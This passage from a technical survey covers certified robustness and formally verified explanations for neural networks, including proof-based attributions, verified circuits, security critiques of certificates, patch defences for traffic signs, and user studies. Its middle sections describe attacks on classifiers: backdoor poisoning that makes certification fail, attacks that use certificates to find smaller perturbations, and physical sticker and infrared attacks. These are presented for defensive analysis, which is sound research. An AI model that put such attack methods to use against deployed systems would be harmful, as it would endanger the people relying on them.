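Finding the smallest change exactly is NP-hard, so Hsieh and colleagues search for it with an attack, which gives only an upper limit on its size. If the attack changes the decision by altering the selected features, it has found a counterexample, which proves that those features form a contrastive explanation. But the attack can't prove that the selected features are sufficient. Even if it needs a large change to the remaining features, a smaller one may still exist. A verifier could prove sufficiency, but the researchers considered verifiers too slow and their bounds too loose.

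The paper's method, Greedy-AS, builds the set one feature at a time and accounts for how features interact. It scored best on both criteria for digits, photographs and text, as expected, since it was designed for those criteria. It also came first in five of six comparisons based on removing or restoring features, which are more independent evidence. For digits, it selected white strokes and also black areas, such as the gap that separates a 7 from a 9.

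*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) introduces EVA, which uses verified bounds. EVA scores a feature, or a group of pixels, by how much the bound on the worst-case margin improves when that feature stays fixed. Its developers describe it as the first explanation method guaranteed to cover its entire perturbation set.

That guarantee applies to each bound but not to the scores, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. The table shows the scores for the example network at ε = 0.6.

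| Bounding method | Nothing fixed | x₁ fixed | x₂ fixed | x₃ fixed | Scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Linear bounds | −0.55 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.35, 0.6, 0.85 |
| Exact minimum | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0, 0.6, 0.5 |

Every bound in the table is valid, but interval bounds rank x₁ first even though fixing it doesn't help at all. It ranks first because fixing it removes the dependency problem, which is a weakness of the bounding method rather than a property of the network. Linear bounds correctly rank x₁ last but reverse the order of the other two inputs.

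Experiments on real networks fit this pattern. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares EVA's results using three bounding methods. Tighter bounds gave maps that scored better on tests of fidelity to the network, but the tightest combination was practical only for handwritten digits.

### Which units a proof needs

A robustness proof for a large network consists of bounds on thousands of units, and it isn't obvious which units matter. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) look at the last hidden layer, where the verifier has computed a range for each unit's output. They search for a small set of these units that is enough for the proof to succeed with the rest disconnected.

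Their algorithm ranks units by the largest contribution each could make to the margin. It keeps the top half and runs the verifier again. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm discards the other half. If not, it keeps the top half permanently and repeats the process on the rest. The number of verifier runs is proportional to the logarithm of the number of units.

The sets were small, averaging 2 to 8 units for digit classifiers with 128 to 1,000 units in the last hidden layer, and 4 to 11 for classifiers of small photographs. A different verifier nearly always gave the same top unit for the properties that both could prove.

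However, disconnecting a unit creates a different network, and the proof for that network may be easier. At ε = 0.2, interval bounds prove the example network's decision with a margin of at least 0.2. Disconnecting the second unit raises this lower bound to 1.1, so the algorithm would keep only the first. But the second unit lowers the margin, and the original proof works only because that unit's output can't exceed 0.9. The selected units therefore show what supports the predicted class, but they can omit units that lower the margin.

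### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem by comparing the reduced network with the original. They search for a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components that reproduces its behaviour while the other components stay at constant values such as zero. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues require that

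for every input z in a ball around x: the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most δ

To check this with an ordinary verifier, they join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input and bound the difference between the outputs. They start with all components and remove one whenever α,β-CROWN can prove that the circuit still matches without it, so the resulting circuits meet the requirement by construction. The table compares these circuits with ones that the same procedure found by testing samples. Components are single units for digits and image filters for the rest.

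| Images | Size when sampled | Sampled circuits that match throughout the ball | Size when proved | Time when proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway pictures | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

On average, adding one to three components was enough for a proof. However, sampling took less than half a second, and all the networks were small image models.

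Holding the removed components at constant values is another weak point, because a circuit may match the full network only when those values are zero. Hadad and colleagues therefore also tested whether circuits still match when the removed components take any values they could reach on inputs from a chosen region. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting removed components to zero passed, depending on the dataset. Circuits with a proof took up to 90 minutes to find but were about the same size as those found with zeros.

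Minimal circuits are harder to find than minimal sufficient explanations. Fixing an extra feature never invalidates a sufficient explanation, but adding a component can stop a circuit from matching. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not, so an algorithm that removes one component at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to match under both kinds of change, the region for the removed components includes the region for the inputs, and a further technical condition holds.

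### Do robust networks have clearer gradients?

Researchers often report that the gradients of robust networks look clearer, highlighting the object with little noise elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues compared gradient maps for the most important unit in each proof. The maps for ordinary networks included many background pixels. Adversarial training removed much of this noise, and certified training removed nearly all of it but also lost parts of the object. They found the maps easiest to understand for networks trained with a method that combines the two.

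This supports the claim for adversarial training, but a more robust network does not always have a more informative map. The evidence is also weak. The researchers judged example pictures by eye, and they compared networks of different sizes from different projects, so training may not explain all of the differences. They also counted every background pixel as irrelevant, which is questionable for digits because both VeriX and Greedy-AS select background pixels.

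Wicker and colleagues measured one aspect of clarity by mislabelling some of the training data in the financial datasets to create a bias against one group, then calculating how much of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. That share was much larger in networks trained for stable gradients than in the others. This is better evidence than a tidy-looking map because the researchers knew what the map should show, but it covers only small tabular datasets.

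A Lipschitz bound alone doesn't guarantee a clear or stable map, because it limits the gradient's length but not which features the gradient points to. Dividing the example network's margin by √2 gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient still switches abruptly from x₂ and x₃ to x₁ and x₂ where x₁ = x₃. If Lipschitz-bounded networks do have clearer maps, their training or design must also contribute.

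## What a certificate is worth to a defender

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They don't dispute the proofs, but they worry that users who hear the word "guaranteed" expect more than a proof about one perturbation set can give them. They object that an input can have a certificate even after an attacker has altered it, that a radius means little on its own, that certificates can help attackers, and that a promise of robustness may displace other safeguards.

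### Certificates for altered inputs

Researchers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues point out that this is true only if the network classifies the original input correctly, which a deployed system can't check.

Suppose an attacker lowers x₂ and x₃ by 0.9 each in the example network's input (1, 1, 0.5). The system then receives (1, 0.1, −0.4) and classifies it as B, with a margin of −0.8. A verifier would prove that this decision is stable at every radius below 0.4, so the attacker's input has a valid certificate.

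The certificate still gives the defender some protection. Suppose the defender accepts only decisions certified at radius ε, and the attacker can't change any feature by more than ε. The original input then lies within ε of the one the system received, so the network gives both the same class, and any attack has left the decision unchanged. To get a certificate for a different class, an attacker has to move the input further, by at least the sum of the two inputs' certified radii, because certified balls around inputs with different classes can't overlap. In the example, the original decision is stable up to 0.5 and the new one up to 0.4, and the attacker used a change of 0.9, which is their sum.

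The objection is therefore serious when attackers can exceed the radius, as Ghiasi and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, their altered, misclassified images had larger certified radii on average than the unaltered images at all four noise levels they tested (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the altered images had smaller radii on average (0.38 against 0.61). To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

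Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates might help to rank inputs by risk, because altered inputs often lie close to a decision boundary and so have small radii. But they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing, and on CIFAR-10 it would have ranked many altered images as safer than ordinary ones. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on. This goes too far, because a certificate at ε rules out a changed decision if the attacker is limited to ε.

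Some misleading certificates come from faulty code. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error in an earlier Lipschitz-based certifier that let specially crafted inputs receive certificates at any radius. Correcting the code prevents these false certificates. Better code would not have helped with the certificates that Ghiasi and colleagues obtained, because those were valid but applied to inputs the network had misclassified.

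### What a radius means

A certificate of radius 2 might cover every other input in a dataset or none of them. Cullen and colleagues argue that users can't judge the risk without knowing how many it covers. The certified regions for GPT-2, for instance, contained no other sentence, while those for handwritten digits could contain a different digit.

A defender can put a certified radius in context by measuring the distance from each labelled example to the nearest example of a different class. This distance also limits the certified radii that any network can have. If two examples with different labels lie 1.0 apart, a network that classifies both correctly can't have a certified radius above 0.5 for both. The defender should measure these distances in the attacker's norm, since converting a radius between norms can shrink it greatly.

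Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to report more of what users need to choose a method, including memory use, running time and how well the work spreads across processors. VNN-COMP compares verifiers under controlled conditions but does not cover smoothing or Lipschitz-bounded networks. Results on standard image collections may not carry over to a user's own data.

### Certificates in an attacker's hands

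A certificate marks out a region with no adversarial examples, so an attacker can avoid searching there. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. These changes were all outside the certified radius, so the attack broke no guarantee, but smaller changes are harder to notice.

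The researchers recommend keeping certificates confidential, but how much this helps depends on the attacker. In their experiments, the attacker could follow the gradients of the certified network. An attacker with that much access can usually compute the certificates too, so withholding them achieves little. Secrecy matters more when attackers can only send queries, because a radius returned with each answer would show them how close they were to changing the decision. A defender can withhold the radii of individual inputs and still publish certified accuracy for a whole test set.

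### Whether guarantees displace other safeguards

A team that believes its network is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures. Cullen and colleagues support this worry with an analogy to differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can turn into advertising, but they have not measured how certificates affect a team's behaviour.

They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection still improves security. They agree, but expect false confidence to cancel much of the benefit. The second is that researchers write for technical readers, who understand the limits. They answer that managers and customers also rely on these claims and may overestimate them.

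Even partial protection can help a defender. A proof that blocks one kind of attack forces the attacker to try another, which may take more effort or be easier to detect. The defender loses this benefit only if they give up some other protection because of the certificate.

Of the four objections, the one about altered inputs is mathematical, because a certificate doesn't depend on the true class. Some of the information that certificates give attackers is also unavoidable. Defenders can largely answer the other two objections, which concern presentation, by reporting distances between classes and listing what the proof leaves out.

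### Forcing a system to fall back

A developer can certify a test set before release, or have the system certify each input as it arrives. In the second case, the system needs a fallback, such as a simpler model or a human reviewer, for inputs without a certificate. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that attackers can exploit the fallback by making certification fail.

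If a is the share of inputs that go to the fallback, then

average quality = (1 − a) × model's quality + a × fallback's quality

average cost = model's cost + a × fallback's cost

Sending uncertified inputs to a fast but less accurate fallback makes the results worse. A more accurate fallback can become overloaded if it is slow. Suppose an app store receives 10,000 submissions a day and people review those that its malware detector can't certify. If the share it can't certify rises from 2% to 50%, the reviewers' daily caseload rises from 200 to 5,000.

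Lorenz and colleagues achieved such increases with backdoors. In one version, the attacker plants the trigger by adding poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the training data. For an adversarially trained digit classifier at radius 0.02, the share of triggered images with a certificate fell from 92.3% to 15.7%. On ordinary images, it fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%, so tests before release would probably not reveal the problem. The largest drop in any of their experiments was 95 percentage points.

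Certified training did not solve the problem. At a radius of 0.05, a network trained this way kept its certificates on 93.6% of triggered images. But such networks classified only 8.8% of triggered images correctly on average, so most of those certificates must have been for wrong decisions. The researchers also adapted existing backdoor defences, which had little or no effect.

In a self-driving car, a small sticker on a traffic sign could act as the trigger, leaving the car unable to certify its reading of the sign and forcing the driver to take over. This attack works even though the certifier remains sound. A defender therefore needs to control the training data, watch for sudden rises in the share of inputs the system can't certify, and have enough fallback capacity for an attack as well as for normal operation.

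### Auditing a certified claim with canaries

Jung and Szyller explain why refuting a certified claim takes different evidence from refuting a tested one. If a developer reports 50% accuracy under attack, another successful attack doesn't refute that figure, because it already allows for failures. If a developer certifies a decision at radius ε, one input within that radius that the model classifies differently proves the certificate false. Smoothing has a stated error rate that allows a few false certificates, so one counterexample refutes the certificate for that input but not the error rate.

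Their audit uses the mislabelled training images described earlier, which they call *canaries*. They label each canary with the most likely wrong class according to a reference network trained beforehand. After training the network under test, the auditor searches for small changes that restore the true labels.

The audit covered two certified defences on CIFAR-10, smoothing with σ = 0.25 and the certified training method CROWN-IBP. The table shows the results when canaries made up 1% of the training images.

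| | Smoothing (L2) | CROWN-IBP (L∞) |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries that the network learned to mislabel | 46.8% | 32.8% |
| Of these, true label restored within the test's size limit | 26.9% | 31.7% |
| Of these, true label restored within the certified radius | 0% | 0% |
| Average certified radius, ordinary images | 0.449 | 0.0459 |
| Average certified radius, canaries | 0.061 | 0.0090 |

The audit refuted no certificates, but its search relied on an attack and could have missed counterexamples. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a certified radius of zero, which means only that they had no guarantee. With 5% canaries, the radii showed a similar gap.

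The canaries, which Jung and Szyller chose from images near decision boundaries, were easier to attack than ordinary images, and their average radii were five to seven times smaller. Small radii are expected near a decision boundary, but the result is evidence that certificates can rank inputs by risk when nobody has designed the inputs to have large radii. Certified accuracy over the whole test set barely changed and did not reveal these vulnerable images.

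### A sample security statement

Traffic sign recognition shows how a defender can state a certified claim precisely. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) notes that a misread sign may cause sudden braking or acceleration, and that a missing result may lead the car to ignore an important sign.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign. They used PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different square mask hiding part of it. The masks overlap so that at least one covers the sticker completely, wherever it is. If the results differ, the defence tests each minority answer by adding a second mask, and accepts the answer only if it stays the same wherever the second mask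 goes. If it accepts none, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a test image, the developer runs the network on the clean version with each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the network is right every time, no sticker of the permitted size can change the result. When a mask covers the sticker, the masked picture is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the network gives the right answer wherever the second mask is placed. Any wrong answer fails the second test, because it changes when the second mask covers the sticker.

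With an ordinarily trained network, this certified only 4.8% of images, because a mask could hide the symbol in the middle of a sign. Training on masked images raised the figure to 60.0%. When Saxena and colleagues added digital patches designed to fool the undefended network, the defended one read 85.7% of images correctly. A statement based on these results could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
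|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows the network and the defence, and wants any wrong reading |
| Permitted change | Any content in one square of 20 × 20 pixels, anywhere in a 128 × 128 image |
| Size limit, in place of a radius | 2.4% of the pixels; if the image spans 80 cm, a sticker 12.5 cm wide |
| Accuracy without a sticker | 93.7% |
| Certified | 60.0% of 2,000 test images, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points |
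| Known failures | At least 14.3%, from one digital attack |
| Unknown | At most 25.7% |
| Valid for | This trained network with this defence, on images like those in the German test collection |
| Not covered | Larger or multiple stickers, changes elsewhere in the image, altered training data, failure to find the sign, camera faults |

The 60.0% is an average over test images, but the attacker can choose which sign to attack. For a smaller network with ordinary training, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits. It would be better to report a figure for each type of sign. The certificates also depend on clean, labelled images, so there is no way to tell on the road whether a given sign belongs to the certified 60.0%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and did not test printed stickers.

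The attacks that the statement doesn't cover are real possibilities. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes attacks on sign recognition that use near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altering all the training images cut a network's accuracy from 99.90% to 10.6%, though accuracy stayed above 90% if the attacker left 5% of the images unaltered. Small changes to every pixel are another danger. Ladner and colleagues report that, on other networks for German signs, the best verifier in VNN-COMP 2026 found counterexamples for 36 of 45 properties concerning such changes.

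For a small network, the unknown share can be zero. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 of its properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. These properties cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than small balls around test inputs. A safety case would still have to address the 47 failures, the sensors, rounding and how the aircraft responds to the advice.

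### What regulators and industry ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples, but the article doesn't set a radius or require a proof. While the Act was still a draft, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) predicted that certification agencies would probably evaluate certified robustness.

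In November 2025 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these rules to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets objectives for developers but lets them choose their methods. Developers could therefore use a robustness proof as evidence without being required to.

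Cullen and colleagues note that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, both treat risk management as continuous work. They suggest that a small organisation might satisfy auditors by just recording its certificates, while a larger one would have to combine them with other checks. Continuous risk management would also mean recertifying the network after each retraining.

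Industry is interested, but there is little public evidence that certificates protect deployed systems. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Ladner and colleagues explain that makers of safety-critical aircraft systems must satisfy certification authorities, and that checking the robustness of trained networks is a crucial step. Some of the properties to be verified allow 2 to 16 sensor readings to change by 5% to 40%, and others require the estimate to move in the right direction or stay within a given range. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Collins presents the networks as a realistic example for future aircraft. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still described certification research as far from ready for practical use. They recommend open, carefully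 checked software, like the shared code researchers have built for differential privacy.

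## What a verified explanation is worth to its reader

Someone reading a sufficient explanation usually wants to know whether the network relied on sensible evidence, or what would have changed its decision. Wu and colleagues hope that such explanations will help people interpret networks. Hardly anyone has tested this on readers, so most of the case for verified explanations rests on what the proofs rule out.

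### What the proof rules out

If the verifier is sound, the features in a sufficient explanation are guaranteed to be enough for the decision within the radius. If the verifier is also complete, every feature in a subset-minimal explanation has a counterexample, so the explanation can't include a feature that never affects the decision.

Unproved methods can raise such false alarms. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), researchers planted misleading cues in training data. Attribution methods picked up visible cues, such as a text tag or a striped pattern, when the researchers knew what to look for. But the methods also indicated that networks relied on such cues when they did not.

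Timeouts reintroduce false alarms, because a pixel may be in the explanation only because the verifier ran out of time. The counterexamples are then the more useful part. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a single handwritten digit. At a radius of 0.25, its standard explanation is too large to be meaningful, but the pixels with counterexamples cover a small area and trace a recognisable change to the digit.

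There are few published cases in which a proof exposed a fault. One is the biased decision about the Derrida text discussed earlier, though the embeddings that change the decision may not correspond to any real name.

### One decision, many explanations

A valid explanation can also leave out a feature that matters. For the example network at (1, 1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, x₂ and x₃ are each sufficient alone. Suppose the network decided on loans and x₃ described the applicant's neighbourhood. A lender who tested x₃ first would free it and report {x₂}. The proof would be correct, but the applicant wouldn't learn that lowering x₂ and x₃ together changes the decision. Testing sensitive features first keeps them out of the explanation whenever the other features together are sufficient.

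Honest users have no neutral order to choose. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Asking for a smallest explanation doesn't decide between {x₂} and {x₃} here, since they are the same size, and smallest explanations are much harder to find in general.

The relationship between sufficient and contrastive explanations gives a simpler check. A feature belongs to every sufficient explanation exactly when changing it alone can change the decision, so one query per feature finds all such features. This example has none.

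Listing every explanation would reveal the role of x₃, but the list can be very long. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains decisions by sets of concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". For satellite pictures of lakes that a network had mistaken for pasture, one of its algorithms found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per picture on average. However, a few explanations recurred across similar decisions. In each of four groups of pictures, at least one of the methods tested needed five or fewer explanations to cover every picture, so a summary of many decisions can be easier to read than a full account of one.

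### Explanations that cover much of the input

The explanation sizes reported earlier look less impressive as shares of the input. Explanations for the small convolutional networks of Boumazouza and colleagues covered about 15% of a digit and 31% of a traffic sign. The standard digit explanations that De Palma and colleagues computed for CNN-7 covered 58% of the pixels, but only 26% of the pixels had a counterexample when they separated out the unanswered queries. Huang and Marques-Silva list explanation size as one of the field's main problems because people can't reason about many items at once.

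Some decisions need a large explanation even with a perfect verifier. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) considers a brain scan that a network labels "no tumour". A tumour could appear almost anywhere, so ruling them all out would mean holding nearly the whole image fixed. The paper proposes including only the most likely sites, enough to reach a chosen total probability. This makes the explanation smaller, but it requires medical knowledge about where tumours occur and leaves the rarer sites unchecked.

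A more general approach fixes just enough features to preserve the decision with a given probability, such as 95%. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that anyone will find practical ways to compute such explanations for deep networks. Anchors estimates the probability by sampling, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

The deletion algorithm also becomes less reliable, because fixing a feature can lower the probability. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features and returns class B only for "yes, no". The input is "yes, yes", so the class is A. With nothing fixed, three of the four combinations give A, or 75%. Fixing the first feature at "yes" lowers this to one of two, or 50%. If the requirement is 70%, an algorithm that first tries removing the second feature will keep it, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

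Methods without proofs can produce far smaller explanations, but their sizes are not comparable with those of sufficient explanations. *EXP-CAM* (2025) keeps only 1% to 2% of the pixels of a handwritten digit while preserving the class and the network's confidence, and describes the result as more faithful than abductive explanations. It tests the decision with the other pixels switched off, which is only one possible replacement for them. A sufficient explanation has to preserve the decision for every replacement within the radius.

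### Choosing a radius and a rival class

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example of how much the radius matters. Their classifier returns class 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), if features can take any value, all three must stay fixed to guarantee class 1. For L1 radii from 1 to 2, fixing x₁ is enough. Just beyond 2, raising x₂ or x₃ alone can change the class, so the explanation grows from one feature to three.

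For a loan decision, the permitted changes could reflect how much each figure might plausibly vary, such as how much an applicant's income might change over a year. Pixel brightness has no such natural range. Showing explanations at several radii, as Wu and colleagues suggest, lets readers see how the explanation depends on the radius, but each radius requires a new set of queries.

Readers may also care about one particular mistake. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network is most likely to confuse with "no passing", although reading it as "60 km/h" would be far more dangerous. An ordinary sufficient explanation must rule out a change to any other class, so the less dangerous confusion can determine which pixels it contains.

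The tool ViTaX lets the user name the feared class. It ranks the pixels by how sensitive the network is to them in the direction of that class, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary together by ε without the feared class's score reaching that of the predicted class. For 1,024 pixels this takes about ten queries. The reader gets a statement of the form "even if these pixels change, the network will not prefer 60 km/h to stop". The guarantee doesn't cover changes to other pixels or rule out a switch to another class, such as "no passing".

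### Inputs that cannot occur

Verifiers usually let features vary independently, even when some combinations are impossible. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that most formal work assumes every input is possible, and that the real constraints are usually unknown. A network's behaviour on inputs unlike any in its training data may also be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls relying on such behaviour to explain ordinary decisions "extrapolation, not interpretation".

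Impossible inputs can also bias comparisons against heuristic methods. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) formally checks explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Some of the counterexamples to these explanations broke rules extracted from the data. With those inputs excluded, the heuristics still made many mistakes, but the share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME.

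Excluding impossible inputs tends to shorten sufficient explanations, because there are fewer changes to guard against. It can also make them misleading. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows this with a classifier that reads only the last of its yes-or-no features. In a version with 21 features, suppose the last is "yes" exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If all 21 are "yes", any ten of the first 20 guarantee the decision. There are then 184,756 minimal explanations made up entirely of features the classifier ignores, and one that names the feature it uses. If the deletion algorithm tests features in random order, it finds that one with probability 10/21.

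Cooper and Amgoud reject an explanation if another sufficient one applies to all the same possible inputs and more. In this example, only the last feature remains. Checking that a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, but checking that no other explanation has wider coverage is thought to be harder, because it is complete for Π₂ᴾ, the counterpart of the class Σ₂ᴾ mentioned earlier.

A faster version uses only a sample of known inputs. With m examples and n features, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes time proportional to mn², even if nobody can inspect the classifier. But the explanations may not hold outside the sample and can contradict each other. In Cooper and Amgoud's illustration, a mouse is classified as a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs, but the two explanations conflict for a platypus, which does both.

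For images, a generative model can restrict the check to realistic pictures, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that someone then has to verify the generative model too.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Even a short list of pixels may not match the way people describe a picture. In the pilot study of *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), participants marked the image regions they would use to justify a label. They often said that two regions mattered together or because of their arrangement, which a set of regions can't express.

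Pixels can count as causes of a network's answer, which addresses another objection, that pixels are not causes. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that, in its setting, a causal explanation of a classifier's output is equivalent to an abductive one. The proof does not show what causes the object in the world to be what it is. The paper also distinguishes pixels that are sufficient for an answer from pixels that are both sufficient and necessary. In one picture, removing the second kind changes the answer from "ladybug" to "leaf beetle".

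Canizales and colleagues build explanations from concepts instead of pixels. They use CLIP, a vision-language model, to turn captions about a concept into a direction in CLIP's internal representation, and they map other classifiers' representations to CLIP's. They can then erase chosen concepts from a picture's representation and check whether the class changes. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the class when all the others are erased.

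The method produced some explanations with irrelevant concepts. When CLIP was the classifier, one of the five explanations that applied to the most pictures of ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The explanation is minimal, so "sausage" can't be dropped from it. For satellite pictures of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" each formed an explanation on their own.

These findings have weaker support than a verifier's proof. The method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the decision away from the original class. Without this assumption, the number of combinations to check would double with each concept outside the set, and the vocabularies contained 150 to 300 concepts. Erasing one concept can also disturb others, and one erasure method often changed the VGG19 network's decisions even when it erased nothing. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts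 were relevant. An engineer could treat "sausage" as a lead, perhaps by testing whether that direction also responds to something else in pictures of ships.

### Whether concept-based models are more robust

Some developers build concepts into the classifier. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a list of concepts, such as a bird's visible features, and then chooses the class from that list alone. The September 2026 study *Interpretable but Fragile?* tests whether this also makes decisions more robust. It compares an ordinary image network with a bottleneck version built on the same pretrained network, using generated pictures of birds and of ten classes of animals and vehicles.

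The bottleneck had no consistent advantage. On birds, it changed its decision more often than the ordinary network at every strength of random change, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference for switching five concepts at once remained statistically significant. The ordinary network also generally had better smoothing certificates for changes to the generator's control numbers. Against an attack that searched for harmful changes, the bottleneck was more robust than the ordinary network to changes in the control numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts.

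On the ten-class task, both networks were almost perfectly stable. The researchers then enlarged the list of concepts from 18 to 27 and to 36. When they switched the largest number of concepts, the bottleneck was slightly more stable than the ordinary network if the list had 27 concepts and slightly less stable if it had 36.

A generator produced all the pictures, and the researchers used only those on which both networks agreed. They also added the bottlenecks to already trained networks, so models trained with a bottleneck from the start may behave differently. Within these limits, a developer who adopts a bottleneck for its readable concepts still has to test its robustness separately.

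### Evidence from readers

Very few user studies, if any, compare proved explanations with heuristic ones. The closest evidence comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which studied sufficient image regions found by heuristic search. A region counted as sufficient if the network kept at least 90% of its confidence when the rest of the image was blurred or blank.

The researchers divided 60 engineering students into three groups. Two groups saw heatmaps, each from a different attribution method. The third saw a graph showing up to three sufficient regions and the network's confidence after further patches were removed. Each student answered ten questions about which of two partly hidden pictures the network would classify with more confidence. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, while the two heatmap groups averaged 5.4 and 5.3. Guessing would give an average of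 5.

The researchers tested reduced versions of the graph with 40 more students. Scores fell significantly when students saw only the sufficient regions, without the effects of removing patches, which suggests that readers benefit from seeing those effects too. However, the questions were about hidden patches, which is close to what the graph displays, so the advantage may be smaller for other tasks. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that heatmaps gave no significant improvement over having no explanation.

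Other studies also support showing counterexamples. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP. People understood the model significantly better when they saw examples of what would change its decision, and they found SHAP harder to understand for inputs near a decision boundary. Results for explanations in general are mixed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists some in which feature-based explanations improved people's performance with an AI system and others in which the explanations had no significant effect.

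Readers may also think an explanation covers more than it does. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an online experiment on this problem, with 316 valid responses across six groups. Some participants saw an ordinary explanation, some also saw a statement of its scope, and others had a conversational guide. The explanations were heuristic, but a similar experiment could test whether readers of a proved explanation understand that it holds only within its radius.
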